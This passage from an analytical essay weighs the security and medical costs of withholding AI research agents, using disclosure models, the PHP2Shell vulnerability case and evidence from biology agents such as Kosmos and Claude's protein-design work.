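| Who still trains agents | All its rivals | Chinese and other foreign developers | Only violators |
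| January 2027 | Rivals have similar agents | The last American agents are the best | The last American agents are the best |
| May to August 2027 | Open models match the firm's last agent, but rivals have moved ahead | Open models match the last American agents | Open models are no better than in January |
| How long defenders lack an equal | Probably not at all | Possibly from mid-2027 until American firms resume and catch up | Not at all, unless a violator overtakes them |

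**If one firm stops**, attackers and defenders both turn to its rivals. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April 2026, and later that month GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was much worse at writing exploits, but OpenAI had a stronger cyber model by June. If Anthropic had never trained Mythos Preview, defenders might have waited about two months for something comparable. That would have shortened their head start over attackers using open models, who would still have had to wait until about August. Safety would also have improved little, because OpenAI would have trained its agents anyway.

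**If all leading American firms stop**, the result depends on whether Chinese developers keep publishing their models. If they do, American defenders can download them, as Hugging Face did during its breach. Defenders would then have agents as good as most attackers', but no head start beyond short delays like the two weeks for GLM-5.3.

If the Chinese developers instead keep their best agents for the state, defenders could be without equally capable agents from the middle of 2027. With the formula above and a five-month lag, the state's agents would be a year of progress ahead by June 2028 if none of the followers' progress depends on the leaders, by June 2029 if half does, and by June 2032 if four-fifths does. The United States could resume training, which Fithian estimated at four to six months for GPT-6 Astra. If American firms restarted on 1 January 2028, their new agents would arrive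 between May and July at the earliest. Defenders would by then have been without equally capable agents for roughly 9 to 14 months, and the gap would last longer if one round of training wasn't enough to catch up.

The security argument against withholding is strongest here, but it depends on a hostile state keeping its agents secret, and Chinese companies have so far tended to publish their models.

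**If all states with large computing capacity stop**, criminals have to make do with existing open models and better scaffolds. Defenders keep the last American agents, which are better. The main danger is a state that trains in secret. If it has a fraction f of the computing power that open-weight developers used before, and progress is proportional to computing power, it catches up with the last American agents after

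catch-up time = L / f

With a tenth of the computing power, a lag of 4 to 7 months becomes 40 to 70 months, so the state would catch up between May 2030 and November 2032. It would probably catch up sooner, because good ideas can replace some computing power and it could try to copy the American agents still in service.

A state willing to cheat could also start from an open model and do only the post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Inspectors might miss this if they looked only for the huge runs that create new base models, even though the long-horizon training would happen in post-training. A ban signed by every large state would therefore protect a hospital from criminals better than it would protect an intelligence agency from a state that cheated.

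## Who gains when attackers and defenders both have the agents

If no agreement holds, attackers and defenders will probably end up with security agents of similar strength. Defenders can use theirs to find and fix flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and every machine without the update remains open to them. Whether defenders gain overall depends mainly on how often the two sides find the same flaws and how quickly users install fixes.

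### Rescorla's doubt

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper he presented at a workshop in 2004, imagined a well-meaning researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. She can tell the software's maker or keep quiet. If she tells the maker, it publishes a patch, attackers learn about the flaw, and they break into machines whose owners haven't updated. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the flaw. Should that person be an attacker, he and a few associates will use it in secret until someone notices, and then the patch and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected number of break-ins only if

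p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where p is the chance that an attacker would find the same flaw, C_private is the number of break-ins during the secret phase and C_public is the number after the patch. Suppose 100 break-ins follow a patch, and attackers working in secret would manage 20. Reporting then helps only if p is above 83%.

Rescorla thought p, the chance that a second searcher finds the same flaw, might be very low. If flaws are plentiful and people find them in no particular order, two searchers will rarely find the same one. If a program has 10,000 flaws and people find 500 of them during its lifetime, p is at most 5%. He also looked for signs that the supply of flaws was running out, but his data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. In that case, finding and fixing flaws would have done little to make software safer.

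His premise that patches reveal flaws still holds. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns volunteers not to put a fix in public code before users can install it, because a change labelled as a security fix "is the disclosure".

Readers on a cryptography mailing list raised two objections that matter more now than they did in 2004. Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla replied that nobody had studied this enough. Birger Toedtmann objected that Rescorla's reasoning left out large-scale automated attacks. With agents, a small group can attack many targets before anyone notices. In September 2026, one hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 websites. If secret attacks would cause 900 break-ins instead of 20, reporting the flaw helps once p is above 10%.

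### How often two people find the same flaw

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated p from more than 2,600 flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, with a low of 10.8% for Chrome and a high of 21.9% for Android. An earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins had found a rate just under 8%. The first version of *Taking Stock* had given higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically.

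Rescorla's condition is hard to meet at 12.7%, because secret attacks would have to cause almost seven times as many break-ins as the attacks that follow a patch.

The true value of p is probably higher, though, because attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret never appear in the data. A quick patch also leaves little time for a second report. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. But some flaws stay secret for a long time. Flashpoint cites a 2017 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that an average of 6.9 years passed between a zero-day's private discovery and its public disclosure.

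All these figures predate capable agents, which could raise or lower p. Searchers who use the same model tend to find the same flaws, as with the duplicate reports about Linux, while different models may find different ones. If p rose to 80%, reporting a flaw would help even if secret attacks caused only a quarter as many break-ins as public ones. But agents could also make the public phase worse by helping attackers turn patches into exploits, so a higher p alone wouldn't show that reporting helps.

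### When both sides search harder

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe present models suggesting that more investment by both attackers and defenders favours attackers at first and defenders later.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 10 serious flaws, attackers and defenders each find a share x of them independently, and defenders fix everything they find at once. Attackers can break in if they hold at least one flaw that defenders missed. The chance of that is

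1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance attackers hold one that defenders missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The risk is greatest when attackers and defenders each find some of the flaws in software, but not nearly all of them. Attackers usually have nothing to use when hardly anyone finds flaws, and defenders have closed nearly all of them when both sides find nearly all of them. A halt that binds both sides would therefore keep today's software relatively safe if it is near the top of the table, where few flaws are found, but would prevent defenders from closing the remaining flaws if it is near the bottom.

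Nobody knows how many flaws remain in most software, but the age of those found recently suggests there are plenty. AI Central (2026) reports that in June the start-up depthfirst spent about $1,000 on computing and found 21 previously unknown flaws in the video software FFmpeg, which human researchers had examined for two decades. *$ cat bugs.txt*, a list of write-ups by the security firm Calif, includes an exploit published on 16 October for a 37-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

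The supply of old flaws must be finite, and some experts expect it to shrink. In The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Jake Williams of the consultancy Hunter Strategy predicts that more long-lived bugs will surface, but says "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". But people keep introducing new flaws by writing new software, much of it with AI. Defenders could therefore approach the bottom of the table for a stable program like an encryption library while staying near the middle for a company's newest app.

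### The race for a single flaw

The example above assumes that every user installs a fix immediately. To see how much delays matter, take one flaw that attackers would find at a rate a and defenders at a rate d. If defenders find it first, they publish a patch, attackers turn the patch into an exploit at a rate g, and users take a time L to install it. The chance that attackers can use the flaw before users close it is

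P = a/(a + d) + [d/(a + d)] × (1 − e^(−gL))

The first term is the chance that attackers find the flaw before defenders do. The second is the chance that defenders find it first but attackers still produce an exploit before users install the patch.

Let a be 0.2 a year, so that attackers need five years on average to find this flaw. Defenders find it at a rate of 0.8 a year with agents and 0.05 under restraint. Attackers take seven days on average to turn a patch into an exploit. These rates are illustrative, and the comparison assumes that restraint slows only defenders. Attackers then find the flaw first 20% of the time when defenders have agents and 80% of the time when they don't. If defenders find it first and users install the patch in two days, attackers still have a 25% chance of producing an exploit before then. The total chance that attackers can exploit the flaw before users install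 the patch is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or about 0.40, with agents, and 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25, or about 0.85, under restraint.

The last two columns of this table show the estimated average time attackers can use the flaw. The estimates assume that attackers who find it first go unnoticed for 30 days, in line with a rough guess that Rescorla cites, and can then keep using it until users install the patch.

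| Time to install | Chance, with agents | Chance, under restraint | Days of exposure, with agents | Days of exposure, under restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 40% | 85% | 7 | 26 |
| 7 days | 71% | 93% | 9 | 30 |
| 43 days | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 43 | 66 |

Agents help most where users update quickly. When users take 43 days to update, attackers almost always get a chance to exploit a flaw, whoever finds it first. Agents still shorten the exposure by about a third, because defenders who find a flaw first prevent attackers from using it secretly for a month.

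The formula leaves out timing, which matters for a temporary halt. In the first year, somebody finds the flaw 63% of the time if defenders have agents and 22% under restraint. With 43-day updates, discoveries in that year lead to an average of 27 days of exposure with agents and 15 under restraint. Restraint looks better over one year because a flaw nobody knows about does no harm, which was Rescorla's point, but it looks worse over many years because attackers eventually find most of the remaining flaws first. With two-day updates, restraint leads to more exposure even in the first year, about 6 days compared with 4.

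The calculation leaves out a lot:

- Real discovery rates change over time, and one side's discoveries may influence where the other side looks.
- Makers need time to write a patch, and some patches don't work.
- Some users install a patch within hours and others never do.
- Having an exploit is not the same as breaking in, and attackers ignore most flaws.
- Restraint that also bound attackers would lower a, and perhaps g.

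If restraint lowered a and d by the same proportion, P wouldn't change. Attackers would be just as likely to get an opening eventually, but they would wait longer for it. Speeding up exploitation has the same effect on P as slowing installation, because only the product gL matters. If attackers needed one day instead of seven, users would have to install patches within about seven hours to keep the chance at 40%.

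### What attackers used in 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group compared the flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 with those that attackers exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

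Attackers did exploit more flaws in 2026. Google counted 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from about 11 a month to 18. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11, and AI Central gives 22 for August alone. If Google's totals include zero-days, exploited n-days rose faster, from about 3 a month to nearly 7.

By that arithmetic, zero-days fell from about three-quarters of exploited flaws to five-eighths. The formula predicts such a shift when defenders find more flaws and users install patches no faster, because attackers then get fewer of their openings by finding a flaw first and more of them from patches. Google's researchers suggest that attackers' use of AI to analyse patches and announcements could be another cause, and both explanations could be true. The counts also leave out unnoticed attacks, and skilled attackers' zero-days are the most likely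 to be missing.

One of the exploited flaws, a serious one that Hacktron's AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, illustrates Rescorla's worry. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more did so within seven. The attackers who used it that week probably learned about it from the defenders. This doesn't prove that the discovery did harm overall, because one of those groups might otherwise have found the flaw in secret later.

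Most organisations can't install patches in four days. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, as summarised by The Costa Rica News, found that the median time to finish installing patches had risen from 32 days to 43. It also found that attackers took seven days to exploit a flaw in 2025, down from 63 in 2018. A typical organisation is therefore in the bottom row of the table, where agents shorten the exposure but rarely prevent it.

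Attackers may have become faster still. In July 2026 attackers were exploiting a WordPress flaw less than two days after the patch came out, according to Searchlight Cyber, the company that found the flaw. The Zero Day Clock, an online dashboard, estimates an average time to exploitation of one day for 2026 and predicts one minute for 2027. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* quotes an estimate of under 20 hours from the same dashboard, but refers readers to a critic who questions its relevance. The average covers only flaws with confirmed exploitation, so it doesn't measure how soon attackers would exploit a typical flaw.

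FIRST, an international association of security response teams, is less worried about the growing number of vulnerability disclosures. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that the association expected about 66,000 in 2026 but found that the share needing urgent action had held steady. FIRST therefore told teams that patch live systems to expect a steady workload, and teams that maintain code to prepare for roughly double the work.

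That advice looks too optimistic for the second half of the year. Judging by Google's figures, disclosures had already reached about 61,000 by the end of August. If attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit grows with the total, and that monthly number rose by two-thirds. But FIRST is right that the dangerous group is small. Eighteen flaws a month across all the world's software is few enough for most organisations to rush patches for the ones that affect them. An organisation that needs 43 days for ordinary patches could install an urgent one in two days, if it can tell which one is urgent. Agents that sort flaws well by urgency might therefore help users more than agents that find additional ones.

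### PHP2Shell

During the "Black October" of 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the language used by about 70% of websites, patched two flaws that could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in. Researchers called the pair PHP2Shell. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) and Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* describe the early history. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reproduces the PHP Foundation's timeline of the final two days.

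- **2024:** A developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed signs of the problem behind one of the flaws. Nobody knew how to exploit it, other repairs seemed more urgent, and the team couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break existing software.
- **30 July 2026:** Calif began an audit of PHP.
- **11 August:** Calif reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on the same day.
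- **24 August:** Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported what it had found in an investigation that began on 19 August.
- **18 September:** OpenAI reported a further line of attack.
- **17 October:** Somebody tried to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers.
- **20 October:** The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, so the maintainers moved the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake.
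- **21 October:** The security company Chainguard published software containing the fix more than six hours too early. PHP released its patches at 14:00 UTC.

AI Central reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) adds that Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had funded Calif's audit, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites*. These links make the discoveries less independent, and so weaker evidence that unrelated models find the same flaws. Even so, within two weeks three organisations found a flaw that had survived for more than a decade. One famous case can't establish a new rediscovery rate, but it makes 12.7% look low for searchers with similar agents.

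Faster discovery also makes slow repairs more dangerous. PHP's patches came 71 days after Calif's report. At the formula's rate of 0.2 discoveries a year, attackers would have had a 4% chance of finding the flaw independently in that time. If agents raised the attackers' rate to one a year, the chance would have been 18%.

Whoever attacked Amazon's decoy on 17 October may have found the flaw in this way or been told about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that the attempt came through a commercial anonymity network, which made Amazon suspect a real attacker. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker knew about the flaw. Many people knew in advance, because Wiz worked on defences with Microsoft, Cloudflare, Amazon and several others. Xataka notes that none of the known leaks explains the attempt, and nobody has evidence that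 AI does.

### Millions of attempts and few break-ins

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the 10 hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and soon millions. Some came from people checking their own or others' defences. Fastly, a similar company, recorded about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaw, about a third of them self-described as defensive.

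Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider disconnecting any system they couldn't fix immediately. Thirty-two British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution. Australia's official website for cyber security advice also went offline.

Three weeks later, the damage appeared small. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly at firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. The security company Sophos had announced that a customer was successfully attacked, but it withdrew the claim on 22 October, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. On 26 October, Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported what seems to have been the first confirmed successful attack,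 on a researcher's decoy server.

One reason is that the flaws are difficult to exploit on a real website. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security partly credits a standard protection that randomises where programs sit in memory. Most of the exploits in circulation couldn't reliably get past it, although the security company VulnCheck built one that could on several versions. The number of break-ins could still rise, since better exploits may follow and attackers may have got into systems unnoticed.

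Many servers will stay vulnerable to those better exploits. The official releases covered only PHP 8.2 and newer, which left more than a third of PHP websites without a patch. The maintainers then published fixes for three older versions, but by one estimate more than 800,000 internet hosts were running versions too old for any fix. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that nearly 73% of installations are past the end of official support, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. For a server that never gets the patch, L has no limit and attackers will eventually get an opening.

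Finding more flaws also meant more work for a small team. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Its security team had published 15 flaws since July and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Two days after the emergency patches, the team had to announce another flaw that the patches didn't fix, though The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reports that only unusual configurations were at risk.

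The benefit of defenders finding PHP2Shell depends on what attackers could have done without that discovery. Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at Wiz, said nobody had dealt with the bug because an attacker couldn't use it, "at least, not a human one". If nobody had agents, the flaw might have stayed harmless for another decade, and 32 government services would have stayed online in October. If attackers had agents, one of the attackers would probably have found the flaw, and PHP's maintainers might have learned about it from the victims. The second scenario seems more realistic in 2026, because attackers already have capable open-weight models.

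### Limiting the damage

Some security experts think defenders should stop relying on speed. In November, Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, told a conference in Dublin that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". He wants them to assume that attackers will get in and to measure how quickly they can contain the harm (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). They would let computers run only approved programs, give each user and AI agent as little access as possible, block suspicious behaviour and inspect data before it leaves.

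O'Brien's example is a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, in which AI agents carried out the later stages by themselves. The institute's systems detected the attack after 19 minutes. Its staff began to respond 19 hours later and needed another nine hours to contain it. A faster patch might have kept the agents out, but once they were inside, most of the delay was between the alarm and the response.

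These measures are attractive mainly because they work against flaws nobody has found yet. According to a briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported by Help Net Security, restricting outgoing connections blocked every public exploit for Log4j, a notorious flaw from 2021. PHP2Shell is similar evidence, since memory protection stopped many attacks and most known victims had left their administration pages open.

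In the worked example, suppose such measures stop three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The chance of real damage is then P × 0.25. With two-day updates, it falls from 40% to 10% if defenders have agents and from 85% to 21% under restraint, so restraint adds 11 percentage points to the risk instead of 45. With 43-day updates, the chance is about 25% with or without agents, which is lower than the 40% for defenders with agents and two-day updates but without these measures.

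Containment can therefore partly replace security agents, and a limit on training wouldn't affect it. But Symantec sells containment products, and a hospital with a small IT department may find it as hard to restrict every account as to install every patch. The same Cloud Security Alliance briefing also argues that teams without AI agents can't keep up with attackers who have them, and Google recommends using agents to repair flaws automatically, alongside better sorting of flaws.

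Some of the best containment also depends on defenders finding the flaw first. Cloudflare's filters against PHP2Shell went live about nine hours before the official announcement and covered even its free customers, including many who would take weeks to update. Cloudflare could prepare the filters because Wiz and the other finders had shared what they knew. If an attacker had found the flaw first and kept quiet, Cloudflare would have had to wait for somebody to notice the break-ins.

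## What research agents have found in biology, and what predictors have found

The medical argument against withholding depends on research agents finding things that scientists with simpler tools would find much later. So far the evidence comes from a handful of systems, and mostly from the organisations that built them. Predictors, and related models that generate new molecules, have a longer record. They would remain available if agents were withheld, so the loss would depend on how much agents add to them.

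### How Kosmos works through a dataset

Kosmos, made by the company Edison Scientific, is a scaffold around existing language models. A run goes like this:

1. A scientist supplies a question and a cleaned dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes.
2. Kosmos sets up to ten tasks and gives each to a separate agent. Some agents write and run code on the data, and others search for papers and read them.
3. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared record of findings. Mitchener and colleagues call this record a world model, though it is much simpler than the theory-generating world model planned for Scientist AI.
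4. It uses the record to choose the next tasks and starts another cycle.
5. After up to 12 hours, it writes up its main findings. Each statement links to the code or the paper behind it.

An average Kosmos run contains about 200 shorter agent runs, made up of 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches. Together they execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers, or about 250 lines per analysis and 42 papers per search. Earlier research agents lost coherence after a limited number of actions. Kosmos avoids this problem because no single agent has to keep track of the whole project. It can therefore work for 12 hours mainly because of its scaffold, although the models inside it also had their own training.

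### Four statements in five, and six months of work

To measure Kosmos's accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of its reports they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for claims about the literature and 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two.

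Those percentages come from 47 of 55 statements, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. The interpretation figure is based on only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Discoveries also usually depend on interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does badly at interpretation because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

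A typical Kosmos discovery contains 25 claims, so a reader should expect about five to be wrong but won't know which. Identifying the wrong ones takes an expert's time, and nobody has an automatic way to tell whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

The claim that one run does six months of research comes from seven estimates by academic groups that worked with the company. They judged how long the findings would have taken them, and the average was 6.14 months. Nobody timed a scientist doing the same work, and people who already know an answer can easily misjudge how long they would have needed to find it. Some of the scientists who supplied the datasets also co-wrote the paper.

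Edison Scientific made a separate calculation, which assumes 15 minutes to read a paper, 2 hours for a data analysis and 174 working hours in a month:

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

More than half of that is reading 1,500 papers in full, which few scientists would do for one question. The analyses alone come to 1.9 months.

The academic groups also estimated how much research time a Kosmos run was equivalent to at different points. Their estimate roughly doubled between the 5th cycle and the 20th, from about three months to about six. That suggests a scientist could stop a run a quarter of the way through, keep about half the value, and decide what to do next. However, the number of findings the groups considered valuable rose steadily with the number of cycles, which is a stronger case for long runs.

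### An explanation for why some neurons age badly

Three of the paper's seven discoveries reproduce results that people had already reached. In one, Kosmos analysed the brain chemistry of cooled mice and got almost exactly the same measurements as the scientists who collected the data. Mitchener and colleagues describe the other four as new contributions.

Their most ambitious example concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region where the damage of Alzheimer's disease tends to begin. Scientists gave Kosmos data on gene activity in brain cells from mice aged 6 to 28 months, and asked why neurons in this region become vulnerable with age. Kosmos reasoned roughly as follows:

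- A gene called *Atp10a* is more active in the vulnerable neurons than in similar, hardier ones.
- According to the literature, the gene makes a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane.
- In the vulnerable neurons, the gene becomes less active with age. Other flippases might make up for the loss, but the data show that nine of them decline too.
- One of the fats may therefore end up on the outside of the neuron, where it acts as an "eat-me" signal to microglia, the brain's clean-up cells.
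- In the same mice, microglia genes involved in responding to that signal become more active with age.

The researchers found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in human brains at an early stage of Alzheimer's.

Biologists already knew about the signal and its role in clearing away cells. Kosmos linked it to these particular neurons, which the scientists who created the dataset had not done. But all the evidence is about gene activity. Nobody showed that the fat reaches the surface of these neurons, or that restoring the flippases would save them. Scientists would have to test this plausible hypothesis in a laboratory before they could start looking for a drug.

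A heart-disease example shows the same split between analysis and interpretation. Kosmos looked for proteins that affect scarring of the heart, using statistical packages that scientists had specified. It found 32, of which 31 were also on the list from a human analysis. Kosmos then proposed a mechanism for the leading protein that depended on a binding site that isn't in the standard prediction databases.

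### From the computer to the laboratory

Robin is an earlier system from the non-profit FutureHouse. In 2025 its developers chose a disease for it to work on, a common form of age-related blindness called dry macular degeneration. Robin read the literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do it. People tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the results and suggested the next round of tests. One of the drugs it suggested, the glaucoma drug ripasudil, increased the cells' ability to clear debris. That is encouraging, but tests on cells don't show whether the drug would improve patients' eyesight.

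Google's AI co-scientist, also from 2025, generates and ranks hypotheses but, as Mitchener and colleagues point out, does not perform or analyse experiments. In one test, specialists asked it for existing drugs that might work against a form of leukaemia and chose which suggestions to pursue. Some of those drugs slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. In another test, it proposed an explanation in two days for how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation and had not yet published it. Penadés later said that the parts of the explanation were already in print and the system had put them together. This was useful work, but it required reading and reasoning rather than a long project.

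The best laboratory evidence from 2026 concerns minibinders, small proteins that bind to a target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to design minibinders for 15 targets. People chose the targets, wrote long instructions and supplied a lot of computing power. After that, they only approved requests such as network access, dealt with technical faults and ordered the finished designs. Claude decided where on each target the minibinders should bind, generated and improved candidates, and selected 30 designs per target in sessions of 24 or 48 hours.

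Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%. For the target RBX1, one set of Claude's designs succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for entrants in an earlier competition. But none of its 90 designs for another protein definitely bound. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the laboratory results were inconclusive.

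These results are stronger than a hypothesis about gene activity because independent laboratories made the proteins and observed them binding. They are still an early step, since minibinders are not a standard type of drug and a good binder needs much more work before anyone can give it to a patient.

Much of the ability came from existing tools. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude operated specialised models that protein engineers already use, including RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN. Those models would still exist if agents were withheld, but a specialist would have to run them, which Anthropic says takes days and often weeks. If the specialist's designs bound 12.5% of the time instead of 27%, the laboratory would have to test about twice as many to get the same number of binders. Withholding agents would therefore take up some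 weeks of a specialist's time and increase the laboratory bill for each target. These losses would become significant over many targets if specialists are scarce, as Amodei believes talented biologists are.

### The enzymes Claude found and Mestre already had

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents in its new biology group had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. An agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the pattern to CRISPR because biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat too.

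Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and asked for interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and cut the list to the 20 most compelling. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

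Amodei wrote that the system might represent a new way to edit genes, but nobody has established what it does. The biologist Aaron Engelhart called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and no peer-reviewed journal has published them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research had identified the enzyme. The company claims credit only for finding the pattern beside it and proposing that the two work together.

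Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had studied the same systems for four years. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, he came across the enzymes in 2022, is listed as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them, and noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had not published the work, but he had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the subject. He and the agents used the same data from a 2022 experiment to support the idea. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew of the systems.

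Mestre suspects that Anthropic trained later models on what he had shared. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them. Mestre accepts that he cannot be sure and that coincidences happen. No public evidence shows that the agents used his work, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the training data and a full record of the search.

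He also objects to the word "autonomous". In an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he argued that experts had already narrowed the problem and prepared the data, so the agents worked within limits that people had set. His description seems right, but most doctoral students also start with a problem that experts have narrowed and data that others have prepared.

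In judging what would be lost by withholding agents, how much sooner the world learned of the enzymes matters more than who deserves the credit. Mestre's group already knew about them and was writing them up, so the agents probably brought the news forward by months or perhaps a few years. Agents could make a larger difference for the thousands of enzyme families that nobody is studying, since a 21-hour search is easy to repeat. That is a good argument if the agents found the pattern independently, but if Mestre's drafts guided them, the case is weak evidence of what they could find where no human has looked.

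### What predictors and generative models have delivered

The most successful AI system in biology, AlphaFold, is still a predictor. It has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Working out one structure in the laboratory can take months or years. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible", but he wants agents for a different purpose, to take over slow analysis and coordination inside laboratories so that people can make the breakthroughs.

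Generative models go further by proposing new molecules. Antibodies are harder to design than minibinders, but Chai Discovery, an American company, reported in 2025 that about 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound to their targets, and that for half of the 52 targets, at least one of 20 or fewer designs bound. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models called Evo to write whole genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, reports that a mixture of these viruses overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus the designs were based on, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not. CAS thinks the main obstacle to using such viruses as medicines is now building and screening the designs rather than computing them, so an agent that produced more designs would not remove it.

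The drug rentosertib has come closest to use in patients. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and another to design a molecule to block it. People chose the disease, made and tested the molecules, and ran the trials. In the phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Among patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, the volume of air they could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres, compared with an average fall of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

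The difference of about 119 millilitres is promising in a disease where lung capacity normally declines. But the two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, the 95% confidence intervals for their averages overlap, and the trial was mainly meant to test safety. Patients who took the same daily amount split into two 30-milligram doses gained far less. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether the drug works. Even so, none of the discoveries by Kosmos, Robin or Claude described here came with a trial in patients.

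This shouldn't count heavily against the agents, because they are newer. AlphaFold solved its problem in 2020, and Insilico began work on rentosertib before language-model agents existed, whereas Robin and Kosmos date from 2025. A drug that an agent discovered last year would still be in the laboratory. The record does show that AI can help biology a great deal without working autonomously for long, at least where someone can state the problem precisely, such as "predict this shape" or "design a molecule that binds here". Predictors don't do the work of choosing which protein to target or spotting something odd in a dataset, so any large medical loss from withholding agents would have to come from losing that kind of work.

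### Did the length of the work make the difference?

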